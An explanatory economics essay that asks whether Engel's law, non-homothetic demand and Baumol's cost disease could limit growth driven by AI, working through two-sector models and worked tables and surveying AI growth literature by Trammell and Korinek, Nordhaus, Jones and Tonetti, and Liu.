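# Engel's law and non-homothetic demand as a limit on AI-driven growth

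## What are Engel's law, non-homothetic demand and Baumol's cost disease?

Artificial intelligence is likely to make some goods and services very cheap. But as people grow richer, they tend to spend a growing share of their money on other things, some of which may be things that machines cannot provide or that buyers want from a person. Overall economic growth would then come to depend on the things AI has not made cheap, and could be much slower than one would expect from AI's productivity gains.

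The argument draws on two older ideas in economics. Engel's law, from the 1850s, concerns how spending changes with income. Baumol's cost disease, from the 1960s, concerns how costs change when productivity rises in some industries and stands still in others. Both can move money and workers towards services, but they work through different mechanisms, and one can operate without the other.

### Engel's finding and later data

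Ernst Engel (1821–1896) was a German statistician who directed the statistical bureau of the Kingdom of Saxony. In 1857 he published a study of what working families bought, based on the budgets of 199 Belgian households in three groups. Families on poor relief, with an average income of 565 francs, put 71 per cent of their spending into "nourishment", which included alcohol and tobacco. The share was 67 per cent for families who were poor but independent, and 62 per cent for comfortable families, who had an average income of 1,198 francs. The comfortable families still spent more on food than families on relief, about 760 francs against 460, but the proportional difference was smaller than for their other spending. Health and recreation took 4.3 per cent of the comfortable families' spending, against 1.7 per cent among families on relief.

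Engel called his finding a law, but his evidence from three groups of workers in one country was thin. He also printed a smoother table covering 29 levels of income, but he seems to have extrapolated most of its numbers. Still, Lewbel (2006) reports in the survey *Engel Curves* that the finding holds in most economies and periods.

Food fell from 42.5 per cent of US household spending in 1901 to 13.1 per cent in 2002–03, according to *Spending on food* by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Differences between countries today are just as wide. In 2022, food accounted for more than half of consumer spending in Nigeria, Kenya, Burma and Bangladesh, according to the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service.

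A fall in food's share of income over time is imperfect evidence for Engel's law, because prices change as well as incomes. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Average share of income spent on food at home in the U.S.* attributes the decline since 1960 partly to rising incomes and partly to a more efficient food industry, which kept grocery prices low. Engel instead compared richer and poorer households at one time, which comes closer to isolating the effect of income. Lewbel points out that this comparison is exact only if all the households face the same prices and share the same tastes.

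Broad categories can also hide opposite movements. Between 1997 and 2025, the share of disposable income that Americans spent on food to eat at home fell from 6.1 to 4.8 per cent, while the share spent on eating out, which buys service as well as food, rose from 4.3 to 4.9 per cent, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *U.S. consumers spent 9.7 percent of their disposable personal income on food*.

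### Income elasticity and homothetic preferences

Economists describe these patterns with the income elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in demand for a good when income rises by one per cent and prices stay fixed. A good with an elasticity between zero and one is called a necessity, and its share of spending falls as income grows, while a good with an elasticity above one is called a luxury, and its share rises. These terms describe how spending changes with income, not how much people need the good, so nursing care would count as a luxury if richer households devoted a larger share of their spending to it.

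Suppose a household spends its whole income of $40,000, and that income doubles while all prices stay the same. The table shows two ways the household might respond, using invented figures.

| Spending on | Income of $40,000 | Income of $80,000, homothetic preferences | Income of $80,000, non-homothetic preferences | Income elasticity in the non-homothetic case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | $8,000 (20%) | $16,000 (20%) | $12,000 (15%) | about 0.6 |
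| Travel and personal care | $4,000 (10%) | $8,000 (10%) | $12,000 (15%) | about 1.6 |
| Everything else | $28,000 (70%) | $56,000 (70%) | $56,000 (70%) | 1 |

If a household has homothetic preferences and its income doubles while prices stay the same, it buys twice as much of everything. Its spending shares depend only on prices, and every income elasticity equals one. With non-homothetic preferences, the shares also depend on income, so Engel's law is evidence against homothetic preferences, at least for food. Many economists now use the name for any systematic shift of spending shares with income, and İşcan (2009), in *Engel and Baumol*, explicitly extends it to cover high demand for services as well as low demand for food.

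Because spending on all goods must add up to the total budget, income elasticities weighted by spending shares must average one. If food is a necessity, something else must be a luxury. But Engel's law doesn't specify which goods are luxuries, and they need not require human labour. Elasticities also change with income. Lewbel notes that the same good can be a luxury for the poor and a necessity for the rich, so a category that gains share at today's incomes may lose it at much higher ones.

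### Baumol's cost disease

William Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) starts from production, dividing the economy into activities where output per hour rises year after year and activities where it rises only occasionally. Baumol attributes the difference to the role labour plays. Someone who buys an air conditioner doesn't know or care how many hours of work went into it, so the manufacturer can cut them. In teaching or live performance, the labour is more or less the product itself. A half-hour horn quintet takes five players a total of two and a half hours of work, and audiences would object if that were cut to two.

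The players' wages still have to rise roughly in line with factory pay, or orchestras will eventually lose their musicians. If factory pay and output per hour both rise by 2 per cent a year, the labour cost of each factory product stays the same. The orchestra has no rise in output to offset the higher wages, so each performance costs 2 per cent more every year. After 35 years, a performance costs twice as much relative to the factory's goods, even though the orchestra has become no less efficient, which is why the problem is called a "cost disease".

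In Baumol's model, labour is the only cost. Output per hour is constant in the static sector and grows at rate *r* in the progressive one, and both sectors pay the same wage. The cost of a unit of static output, relative to a unit of progressive output, therefore grows at rate *r* without limit. This result requires no assumption about what consumers want.

What happens next does depend on consumers. If they go on dividing their spending between the two sectors in fixed proportions, they buy less and less of the static sector's output relative to the other's. Baumol thought that something like this had already happened to large country houses and hand-worked furniture. If instead they insist on the same ratio of quantities (so many concerts per air conditioner), a growing part of the workforce has to move into the static sector. With a constant labour force, total output then grows at

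*r* / (1 + *K*e^(*rt*)),

where *K* is the number of workers in the static sector for each worker in the progressive sector at the start, and *t* is time in years. Suppose that workers begin evenly divided, so that *K* is 1, and that *r* is 2 per cent. Growth starts at 1 per cent a year. After 50 years it is about 0.5 per cent, with 73 per cent of workers in the static sector, and after a century it is about 0.2 per cent, with 88 per cent of workers there. It carries on falling towards zero, even though productivity in the progressive sector never slows down.

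The weak point in Baumol's argument is the sorting of activities into the two groups. He held that an activity's group depends on its technology, not on historical accident, but he allowed that the division is a matter of degree and that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance with spectacular gains in productivity. He put retailing, one of the paper's main examples, in the static group and expected it to absorb an ever larger share of resources. Instead, Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show that retail's share of US employment fell from 10.1 to 9.1 per cent between 2015 and 2025, and the number of retail workers fell slightly. Some of that work may have moved to warehouses and delivery firms, whose share rose from 3.2 to 3.9 per cent, but the way shops operate has evidently also changed greatly since the introduction of self-service and the supermarket.

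Productivity in services as a whole does grow. Estimates collected by İşcan for 1987 to 2006 put the growth at about 1 per cent a year, compared with 1.35 per cent in manufacturing and 1.7 per cent in farming. These figures measure output relative to labour and capital together. This gap is enough to make services more expensive relative to goods, but much more slowly than in the quintet example.

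### Income effects and price effects

Baumol's mechanism changes spending shares through relative prices and does not require non-homothetic demand. Suppose a household always buys one unit of services with each unit of goods, whatever its income. If both cost the same, each takes half the budget. If the price of goods then halves, services take two-thirds of the budget. That share would stay the same if the household's income then doubled, because its preferences are homothetic.

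The example assumes that goods and services cannot replace each other at all. Economists measure how readily buyers switch between them with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below one, a good that gets cheaper takes a smaller share of spending. When σ is exactly one, the shares do not change, and when it is above one, the cheaper good takes a larger share. If a concert hall's audience is happy to listen to recordings at home instead, the hall's share of spending will fall as its costs rise.

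Engel's mechanism is an income effect, so it would operate even if all prices fell by the same proportion. If every price halved, the household on $40,000 could buy exactly what $80,000 buys in the table. Relative prices would not change, so there would be no price effect, but the non-homothetic household would still shift its spending from food towards travel and personal care.

Some economic models include only this second force. Mestieri's lecture slides, *Structural Transformation*, describe a well-known one by Kongsamut, Rebelo and Xie (2001). Productivity grows at the same rate in farming, manufacturing and services, which keeps relative prices constant. Households need a minimum amount of food before anything else, and they behave as if they already had a small stock of services for free, so the poor buy few services. As incomes rise, food spending grows more slowly than total spending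 and services spending grows faster. Agriculture therefore shrinks and services expand without any cost disease. But the minimum of food and the free services matter less as people get richer, so preferences eventually become practically homothetic. Whether real demand behaves like that at high incomes makes a large difference to any argument about AI.

Some of the confusion between price and income effects goes back to Baumol, who wrote that the static sector would not decline if demand were "sufficiently price inelastic or income elastic". These are separate conditions, and either is enough. Spending data can help distinguish them. The price effect is strongest when households buy goods and services in fixed proportions, in which case spending on goods relative to services falls exactly as fast as the relative price of goods. Mestieri, drawing on work by Buera and Kaboski, observes that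 relative spending on goods has fallen faster than that. Price effects of this kind therefore can't explain the whole shift, and rising income is the obvious candidate for the rest.

### From farms to factories to services

Economists call the long-run movement of spending and employment between sectors structural change. In the United States, agriculture's share of employment fell from more than 70 per cent in 1800 to about 2 per cent in 2000, by İşcan's figures. Manufacturing peaked at about 30 per cent in the 1960s and has declined since. Services reached about 80 per cent of private employment by 2000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts somewhat differently, including government and listing the self-employed separately, but its 2025 figures fit the same pattern, with 7.4 per cent of workers in manufacturing, 0.9 per cent in agriculture, and about 81 per cent in services and government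 together. Private health care and social assistance alone employed 13.7 per cent, nearly twice the share of manufacturing.

Both forces helped move American workers out of farming, at different times. *Accounting for Structural Change* (Dennis and İşcan, 2007) breaks down the causes of this movement over two centuries. The income effect was the main cause until at least the 1960s, because people's demand for food grew proportionally less than their incomes. The price effect slowed the movement during the nineteenth century, when productivity grew more slowly in farming than elsewhere. This made farming the static sector in Baumol's sense, and the cost disease tends to keep workers in such a sector. From the late 1930s, productivity grew faster in farming than in the rest of the economy, and the price effect began to push workers off the land as well.

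The rise of services is harder to divide between income effects and price effects. İşcan finds that a model with both effects explains only about two-thirds of it. In *Two perspectives on preferences and structural transformation*, Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi find that income effects dominate in the postwar United States when they sort the economy by what consumers finally buy, but that price effects matter more when they sort it by the industry that adds the value.

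### The claim about AI and growth

Income per person in rich countries has grown by roughly 2 per cent a year over the long run, through electrification, mass production and computing, while workers moved between sectors on the scale just described. Some economists and AI researchers expect AI to raise growth far above that rate. They reason that the supply of human labour limits output today, and that companies can add machines much faster than the human population grows. Once AI can do most work, the effective workforce can grow as fast as companies build computers and robots, and part of its output can go into building more of them. If growth reached 20 per cent a year, income would double in less than four years, compared with about 35 years at 2 per cent.

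Someone who makes the demand argument can accept nearly all of this, including how fast the machines improve, but disputes the step from "most work" to the whole economy. If some goods still need human labour, and people who are suddenly much richer spend a growing share of their money on those goods, the output that AI has multiplied makes up a shrinking share of total spending.

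## How could a shift in demand cap growth?

Suppose an economy produces only two kinds of goods: machine-made goods, M, which AI makes cheaper every year, and hard-to-automate goods, H. For simplicity, assume wages are the only cost, the number of workers is fixed, and both sectors pay the same wage. AI raises output per worker in M by 30 per cent a year, while output per worker in H rises by 1 per cent.

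### Adding up growth in two goods

Modern national accounts calculate overall growth by weighting each good's growth by its current share of spending. In the two-good economy, this gives

growth = s_M × g_M + s_H × g_H,

where s is a good's expenditure share and g is its productivity growth. The formula can use productivity growth instead of output growth because movements of workers cancel out. A worker who leaves M for H produces goods of the same value in either place, since both sectors pay the same wage.

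With productivity in M growing by 30 per cent a year, the economy grows by 21.3 per cent a year when M accounts for 70 per cent of spending, by 6.8 per cent when it accounts for 20 per cent, and by 2.45 per cent when it accounts for 5 per cent. The last figure is not far above the usual rate in rich countries.

Growth measured this way is called chained, because statisticians update the weights as spending changes. Coey (2025) points out in *Beware arguments from cost disease* that if statisticians kept valuing everything at the first year's prices, the rapidly growing quantity of M would come to dominate the total, and growth would not have to slow.

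### What moves the spending shares

To say how the shares will change, one needs a model of demand. A common choice is non-homothetic CES, where CES stands for "constant elasticity of substitution". In the version that Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, use, spending on H relative to M changes as follows:

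change in log(s_H / s_M) = (ε_H − ε_M) × real income growth + (1 − σ) × growth in the relative price of H.

The first term is the income effect. Each good has a parameter ε, and the good with the higher ε gains spending share as people get richer. If real income is scaled suitably, the gap between the two parameters equals the gap between the goods' income elasticities. With a gap of 0.5, a 10 per cent rise in income raises spending on H relative to M by about 5 per cent. If the gap is zero, preferences are homothetic and the term disappears.

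The second term is the price effect. Since both sectors pay the same wage, the price of H relative to M rises by the difference in productivity growth, 29 per cent a year. If σ is 0.5, buyers respond by cutting the quantity of H relative to M by half that percentage, 14.5 per cent. They pay 29 per cent more for each unit and buy 14.5 per cent fewer, so relative spending on H goes up by 14.5 per cent. (These percentages are continuously compounded rates, which can be added and subtracted exactly.)

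The income effect in this model never fades, unlike the one in the older model of Kongsamut, Rebelo and Xie. Some evidence supports the newer assumption. In *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020) estimated demand separately for American households above and below the median income and found no significant difference in how spending shares respond to income. But this is not evidence about households several times richer than any group in the data.

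### Ten years of fast automation

Suppose H starts with 30 per cent of spending, σ is 0.5, and H is the luxury, with a gap of 0.5. The economy grows by 21.3 per cent in the first year. The income effect adds half of that, about 0.107, to the log of s_H / s_M, and the price effect adds 0.145. H's share therefore rises to 35.5 per cent, which lowers the next year's growth to 19.7 per cent. The table shows the result of repeating these steps for ten years under these and some other assumptions about demand.

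| Demand | ε_H − ε_M | H's share after ten years | Growth rate after ten years | Real consumption, as a multiple of the starting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares never change (σ = 1) | 0 | 30% | 21.3% | 8.4 |
| Price effect only | 0 | 65% | 11.3% | 5.4 |
| H is a mild luxury | 0.2 | 71% | 9.3% | 4.8 |
| H is a strong luxury | 0.5 | 79% | 7.1% | 4.2 |
| M is a strong luxury | −0.5 | 40% | 18.4% | 7.5 |

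The table uses measured GDP growth, although the equation calls for growth in the model's own index of real income, which Duernecker and colleagues stress is not the same thing. This changes the results only slightly. With the proper index, scaled to match measured growth in the first year, H's share ends at 77 per cent instead of 79 when H is the strong luxury, and at 39 per cent instead of 40 when M is.

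Most of the slowdown comes from the price effect, which alone raises H from 30 to 65 per cent of spending. The income effect described by Engel's law adds at most another 14 points, and a gap of 0.5 between the income elasticities of H and M is probably high. For the average American household, Comin and colleagues estimate income elasticities of 1.20 for services and 0.83 for manufactured goods, which are rough proxies for H and M. That is a gap of 0.37, and their cross-country estimates imply a gap of only 0.09 for the Netherlands in 2000.

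Workers in the example also change sector very quickly. When H is the strong luxury, about half the workforce moves within a decade, whereas the American move out of farming took two centuries. Slower movement would make the slowdown worse. If nobody could change sector, H would be scarcer and its price would rise twice as fast. After ten years, the price effect alone would raise H's share of spending to 89 per cent and lower growth to about 4 per cent.

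Even so, growth in the strong-luxury case takes about 22 years to fall back to 2 per cent, and by then real consumption is nearly seven times its starting level.

### When the argument holds

Engel's law by itself doesn't cap growth, since the goods that take a larger share of spending could be ones machines make very well, such as bigger houses built by robots. Richer consumers would then shift their spending towards the fast-growing part of the economy, and the income effect would support growth.

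If M is the luxury, the two effects work in opposite directions. With the numbers above, M can keep its 70 per cent share only if its income elasticity exceeds H's by at least 0.68. A gap of that size would put H's income elasticity at about 0.52, roughly what Comin and colleagues find for agricultural goods in the Netherlands. People would have to treat nursing, teaching and live music much as they treat food, wanting little more of them as they get richer. With any smaller gap, H's share still grows until it dominates, only more slowly.

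This result depends heavily on σ. If σ were 0.8, a gap of 0.27 would be enough for M to keep its share. If σ were above one, the price effect would itself raise M's share. With σ at 1.5 and no income effect, for example, H's share falls to 9 per cent after ten years and growth rises to 27 per cent.

σ also need not stay constant. Coey argues that when one sector becomes far more productive than another, companies have a strong incentive to invent substitutes for the slow sector's output, as they did for live music. He makes an exception for demand for "authenticity", which only a human can satisfy. I don't think economists can infer the size of that exception from past estimates of σ.

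The last condition is that H stays hard to automate. As H's share of spending rises, the economy's growth rate approaches H's productivity growth, which sets the cap. If AI eventually raised H's productivity growth from 1 to 10 per cent a year, overall growth could not fall below 10 per cent. Goods can also move from H to M. Suppose that after the ten years in which H grows to 79 per cent of spending, AI becomes able to produce half of H as efficiently as M. Growth would jump from 7 to about 19 per cent. Rising spending on H makes such a breakthrough more valuable, and in the model in Matsuyama's *Engel's Law in the Global Economy* (2019), differences in income elasticity affect where innovation takes place and how fast each sector's productivity grows.

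### A ceiling on growth or a ceiling on income

Income can keep rising while its growth rate falls. If productivity in H keeps growing by 1 per cent a year, income growth slows towards a low long-run rate, but income still rises without limit. Income hits a ceiling only if H stops improving, and that ceiling may be very high.

With homothetic demand, one can calculate it. Set both prices to 1 at the start and hold wages fixed. The price of H then stays at 1, because its productivity is constant, while the price of M falls. The cost of living, relative to its starting level, is

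(s_H + s_M × p_M^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ)),

where s_H and s_M are the starting shares and p_M is the current price of M. As M becomes infinitely productive, p_M goes to zero and, with σ below one, only the first term is left. If H starts at 30 per cent of spending and σ is 0.5, the cost of living falls to 0.3², or 0.09. People earn the same wages as before, so their real consumption rises about 11-fold.

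The 11-fold gain is the product of two equal gains. Workers no longer needed in M move to H and raise its output by a factor of 3.3, and unlimited M multiplies real consumption by another 3.3. If workers could not move, only the second gain would remain.

This ceiling is very sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. If people insisted on fixed proportions of H and M, so that σ was zero, it would be 3.3 times the starting level. At a σ of 0.8 it is about 410 times, and at one or above there is no ceiling. The ceiling also depends on H's starting share of spending. If that share were 60 per cent, with σ at 0.5, the ceiling would be less than three times the starting level. The ceiling is very low when AI transforms only a small part of the economy. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti calculate that infinite productivity in software would raise GDP by only about 2 per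 cent, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of their talk.

A forecast that growth will eventually fall back to 1 or 2 per cent is compatible both with an economy that first becomes several times richer and with one that barely changes. Coey makes this point against people who infer from the cost disease that AI will not transform the economy.

### How much the shift to services has slowed growth so far

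In *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus (2008) found that between 1948 and 2001, American industries with stagnant technology had rising relative prices and made up a growing share of the economy, which lowered overall productivity growth.

Duernecker and colleagues extended the exercise to 2019, using 63 industries. They asked how fast productivity would have grown if each industry had kept its average share of the economy from 1948–52 while its own productivity grew as it actually did. Output relative to labour and capital together would have grown by 0.81 per cent a year instead of 0.57, a drag of 0.24 percentage points. By 2019, this measure of productivity would have been 18 per cent higher than it was. For output relative to labour alone, the drag was 0.16 points. They put Nordhaus's estimates at 0.27 to 0.89 points, depending on the method, and attribute the difference partly to his earlier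 period and partly to his use of hours worked unadjusted for workers' skills.

These numbers are small next to the 14 points of growth that the two-good economy loses in a decade when H is a strong luxury, because the gap in productivity growth between sectors was small. Between 1947 and 2019, goods fell from 45 to 20 per cent of the American economy, but labour productivity grew by 2.05 per cent a year in goods and 1.24 per cent in services. When 25 per cent of the economy moves to a sector where productivity grows 0.81 points more slowly, growth falls by about 0.2 points. In the example, 49 per cent of the economy moves and the gap is 29 points. The historical drag is therefore evidence that the mechanism is real, but a poor guide to how large the drag would be if AI sped up only some sectors.

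On the broader productivity measure, the drag peaked at 0.48 points a year in the 1980s and fell to 0.13 in the 2010s, whereas Baumol's model implies that it should grow steadily worse. *Structural Change within the Services Sector, Baumol's Cost Disease* (Şen, 2020) similarly finds that the cost disease matters less as economies develop.

Duernecker and colleagues expect the drag on growth from shifting demand to stay mild. They divide services into a progressive group, including telecommunications, air transport and retailing, and a stagnant group, including hospitals, schools and restaurants. Labour productivity grew by 2.35 per cent a year in the first and 0.33 per cent in the second. Richer households shift their spending towards the stagnant group, but the two groups are closer substitutes than goods and services are, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 1.03 compared with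 about 0.27. When stagnant services get more expensive, buyers switch to progressive ones by just enough to keep the price rise from increasing the stagnant group's share of spending.

In this model, stagnant services can take over the economy only if their productivity grows fast enough, and even then overall growth does not fall to zero. Slower productivity growth makes these services more expensive, which drives buyers away, and holds back incomes, which weakens demand for luxuries.

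In the model, if productivity trends from 1999 to 2019 continue, annual growth in labour productivity falls from 0.81 per cent in 2019–39 to 0.74 per cent in 2069–89. Even if productivity in stagnant services stops growing, the decline is only from 0.73 to 0.65 per cent. The declines are small partly because goods already make up only a fifth of the economy, so a further shift away from them has less effect on growth.

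In the AI example, if H and M were as substitutable as the two groups of services, and their income elasticities differed as little, H's share would stay close to 30 per cent over ten years and growth would stay above 20 per cent. But the estimate of 1.03 is very close to one, and Duernecker and colleagues report that a version of the model with σ at exactly one matches the economy-wide data almost as well. The estimate also comes from broad groups of services whose productivity growth differed by about two points a year, so it doesn't establish whether patients would accept a machine in place of a nurse when the price gap widens by 29 per cent a year.

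## What do growth models of AI assume about demand?

Most growth models of AI have a single consumer good, so they cannot represent a shift in spending from one good to another. Economists use them mainly to study whether machines can replace labour in production and research. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek survey these models in *Economic growth under transformative AI* (2020, since revised).

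Both 2023 versions of the survey mention Baumol, but only in a footnote. Trammell and Korinek describe a "Baumol condition" in which inputs are poor substitutes for one another, so output eventually grows only as fast as the slowest-growing input. The longer version, from February 2023, extends this to consumer goods. The September 2025 revision does not mention Baumol, and neither it nor the October 2023 version mentions Engel's law. The 2023 versions explain the falling share of spending on food by a price effect alone. Trammell and Korinek write that food once took a larger share because it was scarce and had few substitutes, so its owners could charge high prices.

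The argument that shifting demand will cap AI-driven growth therefore largely combines ideas from separate lines of research. The price effect comes from Baumol, the income effect from research on structural change, and rapid automation from the AI models. Two works come close to combining all three. Liu (2024), in *Generative AI*, puts AI into a model with non-homothetic demand, but studies only modest gains in productivity. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, shows how a slow-growing good can slow measured growth, but uses this to argue that GDP is misleading.

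### Nordhaus's two consumer goods

The 2023 versions of the survey do include one model with two consumer goods, from William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). A unit of capital can produce either one unit of standard consumption, Y, or D units of computer-produced consumption, Z, so that

Y + Z/D = K,

where K is the stock of capital. D grows at a rate g_D, which represents progress in computing, and the price of Z relative to Y falls at the same rate. Consumers have homothetic preferences. If S is the share of capital, and therefore of spending, that goes to computer-produced goods, then

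growth of S/(1 − S) = (σ − 1) × g_D.

This is again a price effect, with no income effect. Suppose computing power per unit of capital doubles every two years, which makes g_D about 35 per cent. If σ is 0.5, spending on computer-produced goods relative to other goods falls by about 17 per cent a year, and consumption growth falls towards the growth rate of capital alone. If σ is above one, consumption growth rises towards the growth rate of capital plus g_D.

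If AI made computer-produced goods good substitutes for everything else, rather than poor ones, σ (the elasticity of substitution between them) would rise above one and growth would speed up. The demand argument depends on much the same question, which is whether buyers will accept the machine-made version.

Nordhaus looked for signs of such a change, which should raise the share of income spent on computer-produced goods. He also tested a supply-side version, in which machines replace workers more easily and capital's share of income rises. By Trammell and Korinek's account, he concluded that the evidence up to 2020 did not, on balance, support either. The 2025 revision leaves out the two-good model but still discusses the tests. Trammell and Korinek report that one of them has extended the analysis to 2025 in unfinished work and that the conclusions still hold, but they give no figures.

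Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) find in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that payments to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent of US private business income in the late 1990s, and have since fallen to 3.0 per cent. Computing power grew enormously over the same period, so one would expect this pattern if computers are poor substitutes for other inputs. But past computers are weak evidence about Nordhaus's scenario, in which AI changes σ, because such a change would appear in spending data only after it had begun.

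### Machines that build machines

The 2025 revision contains a more serious difficulty for the demand argument. Trammell and Korinek, drawing on work by Mookherjee and Ray, point out that capital can grow rapidly even if consumer goods still need people, as long as machines can build more machines. Capital then grows according to

K̇ = sAK − dK,

where K̇ is the yearly increase in capital, s is the fraction of capital that makes new capital, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, and d is the fraction that wears out. If A is 1, s is 0.3 and wear is negligible, the stock of machines grows by 30 per cent a year without any workers.

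The rest of the capital helps a fixed number of workers, L, to make consumer goods. Trammell and Korinek consider the borderline "Cobb-Douglas" case, in which the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is exactly one:

C = ((1 − s)K)^α × L^(1−α).

Consumption grows α times as fast as capital, which is a rate of αsA if wear is negligible. If α is one-third, the 30 per cent growth in machines gives 10 per cent growth in consumption, about five times the usual rate in rich countries. Workers still earn two-thirds of the income from making consumer goods. If A also rises over time, growth keeps accelerating.

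A good can therefore need human labour without capping growth, as long as extra equipment lets each worker produce more. A nurse with enough machines might look after many more patients, but a second set of instruments would not help Baumol's five musicians produce more.

If capital and labour are complements, meaning that the elasticity is below one, consumption can grow in the long run only as fast as labour itself becomes more productive. For example, if the elasticity is 0.5 and workers initially earn two-thirds of the income from consumer goods, even unlimited capital would raise consumption by only 50 per cent. GDP growth would slow too, even though GDP includes investment in new machines. With s fixed, machines would become so cheap relative to consumer goods that investment's share of GDP would fall towards zero.

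Trammell and Korinek set the Cobb-Douglas case aside because it requires an elasticity of exactly one. They concentrate on machines that can replace labour throughout the economy. Consumption then takes off as well, and labour's share of income falls to zero. They also argue that growth itself encourages this replacement, because wages rise as capital accumulates, so a machine that can do a job at some fixed cost eventually becomes cheaper than a person. This argument applies where cost is the only barrier to automation, but not where buyers insist on a person.

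Growth might also slow because rich people stop saving. In Trammell and Korinek's model, savers choose a path on which consumption grows at the rate

(r − δ) / η,

where r is the interest rate, δ is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If η is 2, a 1 per cent rise in consumption makes a further unit worth 2 per cent less. With r at 30 per cent and δ at 1 per cent, consumption grows by 14.5 per cent a year when η is 2, and by 2.9 per cent when η is 10.

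A high η therefore slows growth a great deal, but it cannot keep growth low permanently if machines keep getting better at building machines. The interest rate equals A in this model, so it keeps rising too. Growth stays low only if η rises without limit, and fast enough, as people get richer. This requires more than a maximum level of satisfaction, which any constant η above one already implies.

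Engel's law concerns what people buy, not how much they value consumption overall, so it does not imply that condition. But the saving argument assumes a single consumer good that machines can make. If people mainly want goods that extra machines do little to produce, saving earns a much lower return measured in those goods.

### Bottlenecks in production

Baumol's influence on AI economics is clearest in models of production. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, divides production into many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. Machines do the automated tasks and people do the rest. In Trammell and Korinek's account of the model, if firms automate a constant fraction x of the remaining tasks each year, and people save enough, output per person eventually grows at x / (1 − σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution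 between tasks. If σ is 0.5, automating 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year produces growth of 2 per cent. Continuous automation is thus compatible with ordinary growth, although growth can become explosive once machines do every task.

Trammell and Korinek note that consumers who want several goods resemble a factory that needs several inputs. The analogy captures how spending responds to prices, but not how it responds to income. These growth models assume that doubling all inputs doubles output and leaves each task's share of costs unchanged, which is the production equivalent of homothetic preferences and therefore excludes Engel's law.

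Jones and Tonetti try to measure how much such bottlenecks matter. They had ChatGPT list essential tasks in American business and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. By this measure, firms had automated about a third of tasks in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti combined these estimates with official data on productivity and income shares, and set σ at 0.3, based on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. They infer that machines' productivity at the tasks they perform has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. But this result depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates, and if the true rate of automation was half as high, the minimum gap falls to 0.1 points.

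They then simulate the future in a model where automation also speeds up research. If machines keep improving as fast as they have across private business, growth rises only from 2 per cent a year to 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent above its previous trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

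If some tasks always require people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5 per cent a year. By their formula, unlimited productivity in 95 per cent of tasks would multiply output by about 3.6. In a separate calculation, they find that unlimited productivity in cognitive work that makes up a third of GDP would raise output by only 18 per cent. That 18 per cent excludes anything the displaced workers produce elsewhere. If they could do the remaining work as productively as the people and machines already doing it, the gain would be nearly 80 per cent.

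Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of bottlenecks. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) criticises an earlier version of Jones and Tonetti's paper for assuming that a single stock of ideas improves all tasks, when real companies have strong reasons to direct research at the bottlenecks. It also objects that the model has no separate process by which AI improves AI and leaves out "digital workers", whose numbers could grow with investment and relieve the shortage of human labour.

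The critic suggests these as improvements but has not built a model that includes them, so it is unclear how much they would change the results. Jones and Tonetti's estimates also do not show whether buyers would accept machine-made services, because their σ describes how firms combine tasks, not what consumers want.

### A model with non-homothetic demand

Liu, an economist at the World Bank, reintroduces consumer demand in a model with four sectors: agriculture, manufacturing, high-skill services and low-skill services. High-skill services are information and communications, finance, and professional and technical work. Low-skill services are all the others, even education and health care, because Liu sorts services partly by how digital and tradable they are. Income elasticities differ between sectors, as in the work of Comin and colleagues. Labour is the only input and moves freely, so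 all workers earn the same wage.

Liu simulates three scenarios over a century.

| What AI does | Real income after 100 years, compared with no AI | Average addition to annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Raises productivity growth in high-skill services only, by half | 2.4% higher | 0.02 points |
| Raises productivity growth in all four sectors, most in high-skill services | 19% higher | 0.17 points |
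| Does the same, and creates new products that change what people want | 28% higher | 0.25 points |

In the first scenario, AI initially adds 0.046 percentage points to annual growth, but the effect fades. Richer consumers want more high-skill services, but those services need fewer and fewer workers. Employment in them eventually levels off or declines, and jobs move to low-skill services.

These results are small partly because the assumed improvements are small. Liu's figures show that productivity in high-skill services grew by about 1.5 per cent a year worldwide between 1950 and 2010, so raising that rate by half would add only about 0.75 percentage points. By contrast, the fast sector's productivity grows by 30 per cent a year in the previous section's two-good example. Liu's model also has no capital, which rules out machines that build machines. The headline figures combine income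 and price effects, so we can't tell from them how much of the weakness comes from Engel's law.

The third scenario nevertheless illustrates how demand can change in AI's favour. Income elasticities estimated from past spending may not apply to products that do not yet exist. But the scenario compares the incomes of people who want different things, so it is hard to say what "28 per cent higher" means.

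### Growth in GDP and growth in prosperity

Trammell shows that if everyone has the same homothetic preferences, chained real consumption is an index of how well off people are. If it rises fivefold, they are as well off as if they had five times as much of everything, and the order in which goods became plentiful makes no difference. Neither result need hold if preferences vary between people or spending shares change with income.

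Suppose people consume only food at first, and the supply of food grows by 5 per cent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and once performances are established, their supply grows by 1 per cent a year. As food becomes plentiful, people value additional food less and devote a growing share of their spending to quartets. Measured growth falls from 5 per cent towards 1 per cent, even though people have as much food as they would have had without quartets, and have music as well.

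If the quartets later disappeared, GDP would drop further. It would then be lower than if nobody had invented them, although people would consume the same things in either case.

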